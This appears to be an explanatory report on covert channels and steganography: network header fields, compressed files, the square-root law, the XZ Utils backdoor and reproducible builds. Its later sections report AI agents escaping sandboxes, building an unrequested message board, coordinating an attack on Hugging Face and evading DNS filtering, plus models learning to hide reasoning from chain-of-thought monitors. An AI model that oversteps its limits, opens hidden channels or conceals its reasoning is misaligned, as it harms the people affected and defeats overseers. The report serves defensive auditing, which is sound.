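The generators have changed a great deal since 2005. *A Taxonomy and Comparative Analysis of IPv4 Identifier Selection* (Daymude, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) describes how current systems choose the IP ID. The last column below, calculated from those descriptions, gives the chance that one random value would look genuine to an auditor with a full record of the machine's earlier packets.

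| System | IP ID on packets that routers may fragment | Chance that a random value fits |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | A counter for each pair of addresses | 1 in 65,536 |
| FreeBSD | One counter for all such packets | 1 in 65,536 |
| Linux, outside established connections | A counter that advances by a random step, no larger than the number of clock ticks since its last use | About 1 in 655 after 100 ticks |
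| OpenBSD | Random order, with no value repeated within the next 32,768 | About 1 in 2 |
| macOS | Random, but never zero | 65,535 in 65,536 |

Ordinary tests of randomness would flag the consecutive identifiers from a Windows machine that is hiding nothing, and would pass identifiers that carry encrypted data. macOS never uses zero as an identifier, but a random sender would produce a zero only once in 65,536 packets, so an auditor has almost nothing to test there.

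The published standard can also be a poor baseline. The IP ID normally has no function in a packet marked "don't fragment". *Updated Specification of the IPv4 ID Field* (Touch, 2013) relaxed the old rule that every packet needed a unique number for as long as it might be in transit, which would have limited typical connections to 6.4 megabits per second if enforced. According to the *review of Updated Specification of the IPv4 ID Field* by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's technical standards, the draft acknowledged that looser rules would make the field easier to use as a covert channel. Yet FreeBSD and macOS always set the field to zero in "don't fragment" packets, so any other value from such a machine is suspicious, even though the standard allows it.

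Murdoch and Lewis wrote about operating systems, so applying their approach to AI agents is an inference. The approach suggests that an auditor should compare an agent's identifiers with the output of the software that is supposed to produce them. Suppose a platform's library makes version 7 UUIDs and uses 12 of the 74 bits after the timestamp as a counter. If an agent filled all 74 bits with encrypted data, the identifiers would pass a test of randomness, but each would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of containing the right count.

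This requires the auditor to know which library, version and settings the agent's platform uses, and an unannounced update could cause many false alarms. The approach also doesn't work for version 4 UUIDs, which, like the macOS IP ID, have almost no structure to check.

### Rewriting the fields

An active warden changes traffic whether or not it looks suspicious. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) described one kind, the traffic normalizer, in *Network Intrusion Detection*. It sits at the edge of a network and rewrites incoming packets so that they have only one possible interpretation. The aim was to keep attackers from using ambiguous packets to slip past security monitors. Handley and colleagues wrote that stopping covert channels was not a normalizer's job, but many of its rewrites also remove places to hide data.

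The program norm performed 54 of the 73 possible rewrites and checks identified in a field-by-field review of packet headers. On 100,000 packets recorded at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it made 111,551 changes to IP headers. Most were routine, so raising an alarm for each change would have been useless, but rewriting the headers does no harm provided that nobody needed the original values.

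Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) generalized that proviso in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. Their principle is that a warden should preserve just enough of a signal to satisfy its users and destroy whatever else it might carry. How much a warden can change an image depends on what people can see. A network protocol's specification defines what each field does, so a warden can eliminate some channels completely. Adding noise, a common defense for images, can break legitimate communication over a protocol.

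Some fields are much safer to rewrite than others:

| Field | Rewrite | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and the unused IP header bit | Set to zero | Nothing |
| Priority bits | Set to zero | Priority handling, if the site uses it |
| Time to live, which limits how many routers a packet can cross | Raise to a minimum | The diagnostic tool traceroute; packets may also circulate forever in a routing loop |
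| "Don't fragment" flag | Clear | The method computers use to find the largest packet a route can carry |
| IP options | Remove | Some tools for diagnosing connections |
| TCP window scaling | Remove | Speed on long, fast connections |
| IP ID | Scramble reversibly | Diagnostics that report the number back to the sender |

Rewrites can also interfere with each other. If a normalizer clears the "don't fragment" flag on packets from a Mac, which all have an IP ID of zero, a router may break them up. The receiver then can't tell which fragments belong together unless the normalizer also assigns new IDs. Handley and colleagues proposed scrambling the IP ID to prevent a kind of covert port scan, but had not finished building or testing it.

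Xing, Kang and Chen, in *NetWarden* (2020), tested rewriting header fields as a defense against covert channels. They argued that no detector can be perfectly accurate, because many header values and the timing of packets depend on network conditions. Their device, a programmable switch in a data center, replaces the IP ID with a random number. This requires no memory, though the fragments of one packet would still need matching numbers. Replacing the initial sequence number takes more work, because the switch must store the difference between the old and new numbers and adjust all later sequence numbers in the connection to match.

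In the experiments, an attacker with full control of a server tried to leak a 2,048-bit encryption key. Without a defense, the IP ID carried 16 bits per packet and the initial sequence number carried 32 bits per connection, so leaking the key would take 128 packets or 64 connections. The switch eliminated both channels. Its defenses added between 3 and 101 nanoseconds of delay, which is negligible on most networks.

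Xing and colleagues had less success with the receive window, a field that specifies how much data the other side may send. The connection depends on this value, so the switch couldn't replace it with an arbitrary one and only reduced the channel from 16 bits per packet to 2. At that rate, the same key still leaks in 1,024 packets. They also plotted detection rates against false-positive rates, but only for messages hidden in packet timing, so their results for the IP ID and sequence number show how well rewriting works but provide little evidence of how accurate detectors are.

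A fixed set of rewrites leaves other channels open. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels that adjust automatically to get around filters. Rewriting can also conflict with authentication. According to the IETF review, the advice to rewrite the IP ID was for packets without the Authentication Header, an optional security feature that lets the receiver detect changes to a packet, including changes to its IP ID.

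A platform that replaced the identifiers in an agent's messages would probably face similar problems. It would have to replace each identifier with the same new value everywhere it appears, much as the switch adjusts every later sequence number, and finish before anyone signs the message.

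## Compressed files and images

A platform can safely rewrite a packet header when it knows what each field does. But agents also produce whole files, such as archives, images and programs, which can hold far more than a header. Compression makes much of the content in these files look random even when nothing is hidden there.

### Why compressed data looks random

Lossless compression shrinks a file without losing any information by using few bits for common patterns and more bits for rare ones. Suppose a file consists of a million binary digits, and each is a 1 with probability 0.1. Its entropy is 0.469 bits per digit, so a good compressor can shrink it to about 469,000 bits, each with nearly a full bit of entropy. If the output still had a regular pattern, a better compressor could use it to shrink the file further. Encrypted data has no visible pattern either, so statistical tests have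 little basis for distinguishing it from compressed data.

A sender can hide data in an archive by choosing among the many valid compressed forms of a file. Replacing the archive's contents with encrypted data would stop it from opening. Formats such as ZIP and gzip save space by replacing a repeated phrase with a reference to an earlier copy. If the phrase has already appeared twice, the compressor can refer to either copy or write the phrase out again. It can also divide the file into blocks in different ways. Every version decompresses to the same content, and a sender who can choose freely among N versions can convey up to log₂ N bits. A file with 1,000 independent two-way choices can carry 1,000 bits, about as much as eight version 4 UUIDs.

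Images leave more room because most image formats discard detail. As Vlasov (2019) explains in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, JPEG compression divides the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. A final, lossless step packs the rounded numbers into a file. Most hiding methods for JPEG slightly change the rounded numbers, so the message is in the picture itself, not in how the file is packed.

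Vlasov cites a July 2018 case in which a General Electric employee e-mailed himself a picture of a sunset with 40 Excel and MATLAB files hidden in it. The company's intrusion detection system did not flag the picture.

### The square-root law

Nobody has an exact model of photographs, so anyone who hides data in them disturbs their statistics at least slightly. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) explains the square-root law that applies to such senders. The payload (the hidden message) that escapes detection grows only with the square root of the size of the cover (the innocent material that holds it). A cover four times as large can hide twice the payload, so the payload per pixel halves.

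Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, suspected in 1996 that the safe rate might fall toward zero, because a larger sample gives the auditor a better estimate of the cover's statistics. Andrew Ker of Oxford conjectured the square root law in 2005 and proved a first version the next year.

Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, derives the law for a simple case. The cover is n independent bits, each a 1 with probability p. The sender replaces a small fraction β of them with message bits that are 1 with probability q. The relative entropy between innocent and altered covers, which is Cachin's measure of detectability, is then approximately

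D ≈ nβ²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2)

This grows in proportion to n and to the square of β. To keep it constant, the sender has to reduce β in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of replaced bits, βn, grows only in proportion to √n.

Counting ones gives the same result. Suppose each cover bit is a one with probability p = 0.5, and each replacement bit is a one with probability q = 0.6. In a cover of a million bits, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 500. Replacing 1,000 bits adds about 100 ones, well within the normal variation. In four million bits the standard deviation doubles to 1,000, so the sender can replace 2,000 bits at the same risk of detection. A sender who always replaced one bit in 1,000 would stand out in a long enough cover. In a billion bits, that would add about 100,000 ones, while the standard deviation is about 16,000.

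Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for somewhat more realistic covers. If the number of changes grows faster than √n, an auditor with enough cover can make both the false-positive rate and the share of missed messages as small as desired. If it grows more slowly, every detector ends up close to guessing. The proof rests on four assumptions:

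- the hiding method changes each element of the cover independently of the others;
- the cover is a Markov chain, in which each element depends statistically only on the one before it;
- altered covers have a different distribution from innocent ones;
- the auditor knows the cover distribution and the hiding method.

Real auditors don't know the distribution of photographs either, but Filler notes that the law already applies when the auditor can build any detector that works better than chance. Ker proved a parallel result for auditors with imperfect knowledge in a 2010 paper, *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*. The exact growth rate depends on the sender's coding, and the best codes raise it to order √n log n.

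*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) points out that the law leaves the scaling constant undetermined, so an auditor needs experiments to determine how many bits can be safely hidden in a particular image.

### Tests on photographs

Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested the law on single images with real hiding methods. For the method F5, they took JPEG images of increasing size and found the largest payload that kept the detector's error at a fixed level. The error is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of missed messages, so guessing gives 50 percent. Filler reports that the payload grew as n^0.532 at an error of 10 percent and as n^0.535 at 25 percent, where n is the number of nonzero rounded values that F5 could use. The law predicts an exponent of 0.5. With the measured exponents,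 a cover four times as large can carry about 2.1 times the payload.

Vlasov repeated the test in 2019 with a newer hiding method, which concentrates its changes in the busy parts of a picture, and a detector that measured 22,510 features of each image. One set had 9,539 photographs that a Flickr user took with one camera, and the other had 10,000 photographs from several cameras. The detector's error was 22 percent for a payload of 36,223 bits (about 4.5 kilobytes) in Flickr images of 1056 by 792 pixels, and 20 percent for 41,287 bits in images of 1792 by 1344 pixels from the other set.

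Vlasov then varied the image size and increased the payload at four different rates:

| How the payload grew | What happened to detection in larger images |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Became less accurate |
| With √N, where N is the number of pixels | Stayed about the same |
| With √N log N | Stayed about the same, with slightly less drift |
| In proportion to N | Became more accurate |

A fixed message of 70,252 bits was always detectable in a Flickr image of 320 by 240 pixels, where it took up almost one bit per pixel. It became steadily harder to detect as image size increased. Vlasov made the smaller images by cropping the larger ones around the center, which may have changed more than their size, and ran the detector only once for each combination. But the two sets agree with each other and with the results from 2008.

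An error of 22 percent would make the detector nearly useless for checking single images. If it flagged 22 percent of innocent images, a platform whose agents sent 10,000 of them a day would get 2,200 false alarms. The test also favored the detector, because Vlasov trained it on the same kind of photographs, hiding method and payload size used in the test.

The law is more useful to an auditor who keeps records, because it applies to batches of files as well as to single ones. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of the field, detection of a sender who uses n images becomes nearly certain if the total payload grows faster than √n. An agent that sends 10,000 pictures can therefore hide only 10 times as much as one that sends 100. To benefit from this, the auditor has to combine weak evidence from many files into one verdict, and Ker wrote in 2010 that no good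 general way of doing so was known.

### When the sender knows the cover exactly

All of this depends on the sender making small statistical errors that add up. When the sender can match the cover distribution exactly, as with version 4 UUIDs, q = p in Filler's formula and the relative entropy stays at zero. The payload can then grow in proportion to the cover's size, up to the cover's full entropy.

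Wang and Moulin calculated the capacity of undetectable channels in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* and found that, in one simple binary model, requiring perfect undetectability does not reduce capacity. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt" for this reason. Some models of hidden communication allow payloads that grow linearly, and researchers disagree about which models are realistic. The law is probably the better guide for photographs, but not for images from a generative model whose probabilities the sender can calculate.

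Knowing exactly how a file was produced can also help the auditor, provided that honest outputs have little entropy. A lossless compressor is normally deterministic, so the same content, version and settings give the same file every time. If the auditor knows all three, only one file is honest, and any other valid compressed file with the same content is suspect.

### Recompressing to a standard form

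A platform can block this channel without having to detect it, by decompressing each file an agent produces and recompressing the content with a program and settings the platform chooses. This is canonicalization, like keeping only one of the two equivalent forms of an ECDSA signature. Every compressed form the agent could have chosen becomes the same file, so the capacity of that choice falls to zero. The platform also has to standardize the dates, comments and order of files in an archive, because a compressor may otherwise copy them unchanged.

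Recompression takes computing time and changes the file's bytes, so it has to happen before anyone signs the file or publishes its hash. An auditor who can't alter the file can still recompress a copy and compare the two. Unlike replacing the file, this comparison can raise a false alarm, because a mismatch may mean only that the agent used a different version of the compressor.

Neither method affects a message hidden in the content itself. If an agent hides data in the wording of a report, the data will survive any amount of lossless recompression. So will a message in the rounded numbers of a JPEG image, because repacking the numbers doesn't change them. Rounding the numbers again more coarsely would damage the message, but it would also degrade the picture, and a sender can guard against the damage with error correction.

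That protection has limits when the sender and receiver share no secret key. Li and Craver (2011) showed in *A square-root law for active wardens* that the number of errors needed to disrupt the message in such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. Spreading a message over a larger image therefore makes it less robust. This result does not apply to an agent that already shares a key with its accomplice.

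### The XZ Utils backdoor

Canonical recompression also requires a file that decompresses properly. Developers of compression software keep damaged files to test how their programs handle them. In 2024, an attacker used such test files to hide the XZ Utils backdoor, one of the best-known attacks on open-source software.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of many Linux systems. On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, announced that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. In his message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he explained that the malicious code affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it in a way that loads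 the library.

Freund found the hidden data by accident. Over several weeks, he noticed that SSH logins on computers running a development version of Debian used a lot of processor time, and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8 seconds with the altered library. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found that the fault came from the XZ project itself, where an account with permission to change the code had added the files. He thought the account's owner was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in, and considered the break-in less likely.

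Most of the malicious code was in two binary test files. According to Patrakov's (2024) reply to Freund's announcement, one was named as a corrupt file and the other as a good, large compressed file. Reviewers could learn almost nothing by reading either. A compressed file is supposed to look random, and a deliberately corrupt one isn't supposed to open, so reviewers had no normal appearance to compare it with. Another part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release archives that distributions download, so reviewers of the public repository would have missed it too.

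Freund observed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the files, which was the one visible clue. A reviewer who asked what the files were for, or how their author had made them, would have had better grounds for suspicion than any statistical test could give.

The hidden code was also fairly large. The compressed copy Freund attached to the announcement was 36 kilobytes, as much as about 2,400 version 4 UUIDs could hold. A malfunction that slowed down logins exposed the backdoor, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. By then, few distributions had adopted the affected versions, mostly in prerelease form.

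### Reproducible builds

Most people install software as compiled programs, which are as hard to read as compressed files. Even if the source code is public, users can't easily tell whether a program came from it. Reproducible builds are the remedy. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the program.

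The distributor records which versions of which tools it used. Independent parties recreate that environment, rebuild the program and compare hashes, short fingerprints that in practice differ whenever the files differ. This replay removes the producer's freedom much as canonical recompression does. A compiled program normally reflects many incidental choices, such as the time and folder of the build. Once a build is reproducible, those choices can't carry a hidden message, so any such message has to be in the source code, the tools or the instructions.

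Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, publishes detailed figures. Levsen reported these for ordinary 64-bit PCs in May 2026:

| Part of Debian | Packages rebuilt identically | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Next release (forky) | 97.2% | 512 |
| Current release (trixie) | 95.6% | 803 |
| Newer software for trixie (backports) | 83.5% | 32 |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 15 |

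The low figures for security updates and backports come from small collections, where a few failures lower the percentage considerably. In separate test builds by Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, 95.4 percent of the packages in forky were reproducible and 3.3 percent were not. Most of the remaining packages failed to build. These tests deliberately vary the build conditions to find what causes differences, whereas the rebuilds in the table copy Debian's original conditions as closely as possible.

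Nearly all of the 512 remaining failures are probably innocent, so auditors could easily overlook a malicious package among them. Levsen lists timestamps and build paths as the most common causes and adds that there might be backdoors among the rest. Debian has therefore begun to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that since May 9 the team's software has blocked new packages that can't be reproduced, and existing ones that no longer can be, from entering the next release. The team still allows exceptions.

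Other software is further behind. In August 2026, the Python developer Brett Cannon wrote in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python's main package collection still had no defined way to do reproducible builds. He argues that just recording the build tools would help, because users could then check whether a developer had used one known to be compromised.

Cannon's example of the danger is SolarWinds, whose network software attackers altered during the build. An independent rebuild from clean source code would have produced a different hash. But software that builds reproducibly can still be insecure, as Levsen points out. A rebuild would not have exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils, because the malicious files were part of the official release. Anyone who rebuilt the library from that release under the same conditions would have obtained the same backdoor and a matching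 hash. Comparing the release archive with the public repository could have exposed the part that was only in the archive, although the two often differ for legitimate reasons.

Matching hashes also prove little if the rebuilders aren't independent, or if they all use the same compromised compiler. Levsen counted only five or six rebuilding services for Debian and urged the audience to set up more instead of trusting his. Nobody can rebuild a photograph, which has no source code, or a file that depends on random inputs the producer didn't record.

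An agent that writes software could still hide data in the source code, for example in its choice of names, the order of its functions or its test files. A platform could block the test-file channel by refusing binary data unless the agent also supplies a short, readable program that generates it. Running this program would recreate even a deliberately corrupt file exactly. The agent would still choose the program's settings, but a reviewer could read them and ask why each one was there.

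## What AI agents have been observed to do

People hid the stolen files in the sunset picture and the backdoor in the XZ test files. Whether AI agents do the same depends on three separate questions: can a model hide a message when asked, does it do so unasked, and have agents used random-looking artifacts to do so? A model that can hide a message on request may never do so unasked, so success in a test of ability is weak evidence that an agent will hide messages on its own.

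*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* tests models' ability to hide information separately from their inclination to do so. It trains models to develop hiding schemes and tests whether they hide messages when prompted. To test inclination, it uses scenarios in which a model would be likely to hide its reasoning but the prompt doesn't ask it to.

### Hiding a message when asked

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could hide information from an observer when prompted to. The models of the time had limited ability, though GPT-4 was clearly better at it than the others.

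Much of the later work is about the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers use monitors, often other language models, to check this text for signs of misbehavior, and a model that could hide its reasoning there would evade them. The receiver in this case is the model itself, which has to use the hidden step later in the same answer. The message can be short, but it has to be accurate.

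In *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behavior, to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to encode the parts of its reasoning that a simple task depended on. The model learned to do this, but in most attempts it either didn't discover a code that training could reward or found a way to exploit a monitor instead.

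*NEST* (February 2026) prompted 34 models, from past generations to the newest then available, to work out an intermediate result and, in the same step of computation, hide it in a sensible answer to an unrelated question. The best models managed only the simplest kinds of hiding, such as acrostics, and only in toy tasks that involved counting. The paper concluded that developers didn't yet need to monitor agents for steganography, but should keep testing because the models were improving. That advice is now ten months old, and the agents in the incidents described below ran on newer models.

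Prompted tests also give only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model may fail because the prompt was poor, or because it recognizes a test and holds back. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, which Shikhar Shiromani and three coauthors published on December 4, 2026, looks for the ability indirectly, by examining how training on one task affects another. An indirect measure would be most useful for a model that hides its ability when asked to show it.

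### OpenAI's tests of isolated agents

The most widely reported demonstration involved hardware instead of text. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, describes how the company protects the systems on which it trains and evaluates its most advanced models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the defenses to find weaknesses. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware), reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

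In the communication tests, the agents ran in separate virtual machines, with no network connection between them and no shared file they could write to. According to Antipov (2026), in *Изолированные ИИ научились переговариваться через кеш CPU. OpenAI раскрыла опасный эксперимент*, researchers explicitly told the agents to exchange synthetic secrets. The agents succeeded by using hardware that their virtual machines shared. Lampson had warned of a similar problem in 1973, that a confined program could leak data through its effect on the rest of the computer.

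How much the tests reveal about the agents depends on how much help the agents had. According to 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), in most of the tests the researchers told the agents which channel to try or gave them a scheme for encoding and decoding. Antipov says this of "many" tests, not most. Both accounts describe one test with less help, in which the agents built a channel, agreed on a code and exchanged the information. 凤凰网 says the agents started from a fairly broad list of vulnerabilities, while Antipov says they started from a vulnerability that the researchers had suggested.

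Whichever account is more accurate, the tests provide almost no evidence about spontaneous behavior, because the researchers assigned the exchange. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* likewise reports that the agents found ways around the isolation "when asked". The test in which the agents got less help is better evidence of their ability than the others. When agents follow a supplied scheme, their success shows that the hardware leaks. If they devise the scheme themselves, it also shows that they can find and use a leak from a general hint.

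The conditions also favored the attackers in other ways. Antipov reports that OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration files and technical documents, and let them work on specially prepared copies of its infrastructure. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that language models process. The models included the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal frontier model. OpenAI cautions that its research settings differ from its products, partly because models in development may not have completed their safety training.

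Both press accounts say most of the channels were slow and hard to use, but a slow channel can still do harm. At a tenth of a bit per second, the auditing threshold in the 1985 US guideline, a channel would leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 43 minutes. Tom's Hardware also points out that a hijacked agent on a shared cloud server could, in theory, pass data to another program on the same machine without network monitors detecting it.

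### Communication that nobody requested

Evidence of unrequested behavior comes from training experiments and from incidents. Developers have an incentive to penalize a model for expressing harmful intentions in its chain of thought, since customers and regulators dislike seeing them. In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, researchers penalized certain wording during training, and the models learned to encode their reasoning. Nobody told the models to hide anything, but the penalty rewarded them for doing so, so the result is more a warning about training methods than evidence that models hide things of their own accord.

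Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of current models, when rewarded as a team, learned over repeated exchanges to communicate information that the sender was told to keep confidential.

The largest known incident began in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were supposed to work independently and had no direct internet access, but they could use Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. Cyber Security News reports that they created a shared message board by writing files and directory names into it. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more experimental research model, running with reduced safety controls.

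Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, traced the main board to a single agent, whose first message dates from July 8, 2026. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and exchanged over 1,000 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part. They used the board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The message board was a covert channel that nobody had requested, but it was not steganography. Dozens of agents with no key or prior agreement could recognize the messages and reply to them, so an auditor who looked at the same names could have done so too.

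The agents' behavior is also less surprising than it would be in ordinary work, because the evaluations tested their ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. Looking for unintended uses of a package service was close to what OpenAI had asked of them. The outside evidence is thorough in some respects, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of only six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

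OpenAI had earlier signs of the problem. Its technical report on the incident dates the first unexpected communication through Artifactory to May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 that staff traced to an improvised message board. The staff underestimated the channel and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

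In a second incident, on September 20, an internal research model was using clues from a blog to search for information about a person. When the search stalled, the model exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. The task did not involve testing the network's defenses, so this incident is stronger evidence than the message board incident that an agent may cross a boundary without any suggestion that it do so.

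Antipov reports that the monitoring system detected the activity about 12 minutes after the agent's request succeeded, and an employee confirmed the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. In that time, a channel carrying a tenth of a bit per second could have leaked about 900 bits, or three encryption keys. A later review found other DNS requests to outside systems that the monitors had not rated as serious enough.

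Neither press account describes an attempt to disguise the September messages as innocent traffic. Together with the message board, the incident shows that agents sometimes open unauthorized lines of communication on their own. This differs from hiding a message in ordinary-looking output. An agent that only needs help with a task has little reason to conceal its request unless it expects someone to interfere.

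Asking a model what it would do is a poor way to predict its behavior. 凤凰网 describes experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute that followed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to its test. When the institute had the model continue the task in simulations, it almost always attacked, even after the instructions made clearer that the target was real and unrelated to the evaluation. When researchers asked the model about the same behavior in separate runs, it increasingly acknowledged that the behavior was out of bounds as the description became clearer. The institute cautions that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being evaluated.

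### What OpenAI changed

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally running its most capable models with tools for 11 days, and resumed on October 1. It also decided not to train the research model involved any further.

The biggest lasting change, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, is that OpenAI no longer lets its frontier models use the live internet during training. Instead, the models practice on a large collection of indexed and stored web pages. OpenAI couldn't disconnect the whole system because its staff need some outside connections to run and monitor experiments, so other barriers have to keep agents from using those connections.

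OpenAI also patched software, tightened its network rules and adjusted its monitoring in response to the tests, according to 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026). Some of the weaknesses were in widely used open-source programs for isolating software, and OpenAI is helping to fix them. It will also use large-scale attacks by its own models as part of its argument that future frontier training is safe to carry out.

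OpenAI also strengthened its emergency-stop mechanisms before work resumed, according to Antipov. These mechanisms help only after someone notices a problem. In July and August, the independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and found flaws, one of which might have let hundreds of recent actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators did not check the fixes.

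These measures protect some boundaries better than others. Training on stored web pages removes a receiver on the internet, but two agents on the same physical machine can exchange data without it. Patches can close a particular leak between them, but ruling out all leaks through shared hardware would require running the agents on separate machines, which costs more and leaves some of the equipment idle. Similarly, giving every agent its own copy of a package service would have removed the message board without anyone having to read the messages.

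### Random-looking artifacts

No agent in these experiments and incidents hid a message in a nonce, a random identifier, a seed or a compressed file. The closest case is the message board, because programs often give temporary files random names. But the agents used names that others could recognize as messages, so the case gives no direct evidence about random-looking names.

The lack of observed cases is weak evidence that agents don't hide messages in random-looking outputs. People noticed the message board and the September requests because the activity looked unusual. Auditors who examined only the values of version 4 UUIDs would find no cases even if agents hid messages there every day.

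The poor results in *NEST* also offer little reassurance. Its models had to hide a result in text that also made sense as an answer to another question. A random field doesn't have to make sense, and agents can usually run software instead of doing all the work within a single step of computation. The test therefore probably underestimates what an agent with tools could do with a random field, although it wasn't designed to measure that.

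A direct experiment would give agents ordinary work that calls for many random identifiers. Some agents would also have confidential information and a reason to pass it on, and the others would have nothing to leak. The instructions would not mention hidden messages or suggest a channel. Researchers would record whether each identifier came from the agent itself or from the platform's generator, and compare how often the two groups supplied their own.

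A difference between the groups would not prove that the identifiers contained messages, since some agents might supply their own values out of convenience. But researchers could then examine the code and chain of thought behind those values for a change in how the agents produced them. A record of the agents' actions could reveal such a change even if the identifiers passed every test of randomness.

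## Random strings written by language models

An agent that needs a random-looking string can write one itself or call a program, such as the operating system's random generator. The two kinds of string have very different statistics, though they may look equally jumbled. Language models are poor at making up random strings, and the patterns in their strings are regular enough that an auditor can often recognize one that a model wrote itself.

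### Why models write biased strings

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and sampling software with its own seed draws one. To write a uniformly random string, the model would have to give every allowed character the same probability at every step.

Language models asked for random strings rarely give the possible symbols similar probabilities. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for random sequences of two symbols and examined the probability of each symbol at each step. For most pairs of symbols, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, one symbol was more than twice as likely as the other, so random sampling had less effect on which symbol was chosen.

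Some of the bias comes from alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and behave safely. West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The base model's answers were fairly close to uniform, but the aligned versions strongly preferred 7, as people do. The 70-billion-parameter models did worse than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

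When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at a time, the aligned versions used the numbers more evenly, but their lists most often contained no repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random lists of ten such numbers has no repeats.

### Sixteen characters from an alphabet of 95

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models on strings that look much like an agent's identifiers. Each model wrote random 16-character strings using the 95 printable ASCII characters. Each produced 200 strings in each of five repeats, or 16,000 characters in total.

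A perfect generator would give each character log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits of entropy, and the whole string about 105 bits. To measure how far the models fell short of uniformity, Guo and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. They put the 95 characters in their standard order and compared two running totals. F(x) is the share of characters that should come at or before position x, and Fₙ(x) is the share that did so in the sample of n characters. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

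D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

It is zero for a perfect match and can't exceed 1. Because of chance and a small rounding effect, a perfect generator would score about 0.02 on the 3,200 characters of one repeat. All six models scored at least four times as high:

| Model | Characters used, out of 95 | Mean KS statistic | Highest possible entropy of 16 such characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 0.082 | 105 bits |
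| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 0.118 | 97 bits |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 | 0.121 | 105 bits |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29 | 0.155 | 78 bits |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 58 | 0.158 | 94 bits |
| Grok-4.20 | 82 | 0.197 | 102 bits |

The last column is calculated from the number of characters each model used, as if the model picked them independently and equally often, so the real entropy is lower.

The KS statistic is a poor measure of how far the entropy falls below 105 bits. Grok-4.20 has the highest score but used nearly three times as many different characters as Kimi-K2.5. A gap of 0.197 guarantees only that at least about 2 of the 105 bits are lost. The statistic also ignores the order of characters within a string, where much of the loss can occur. When Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.5-27B, write random strings as seeds, it repeatedly began them with the same eight characters, K7mP9xQ2. A string that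 always begins with the same eight characters loses the roughly 53 bits of entropy that eight random characters would have.

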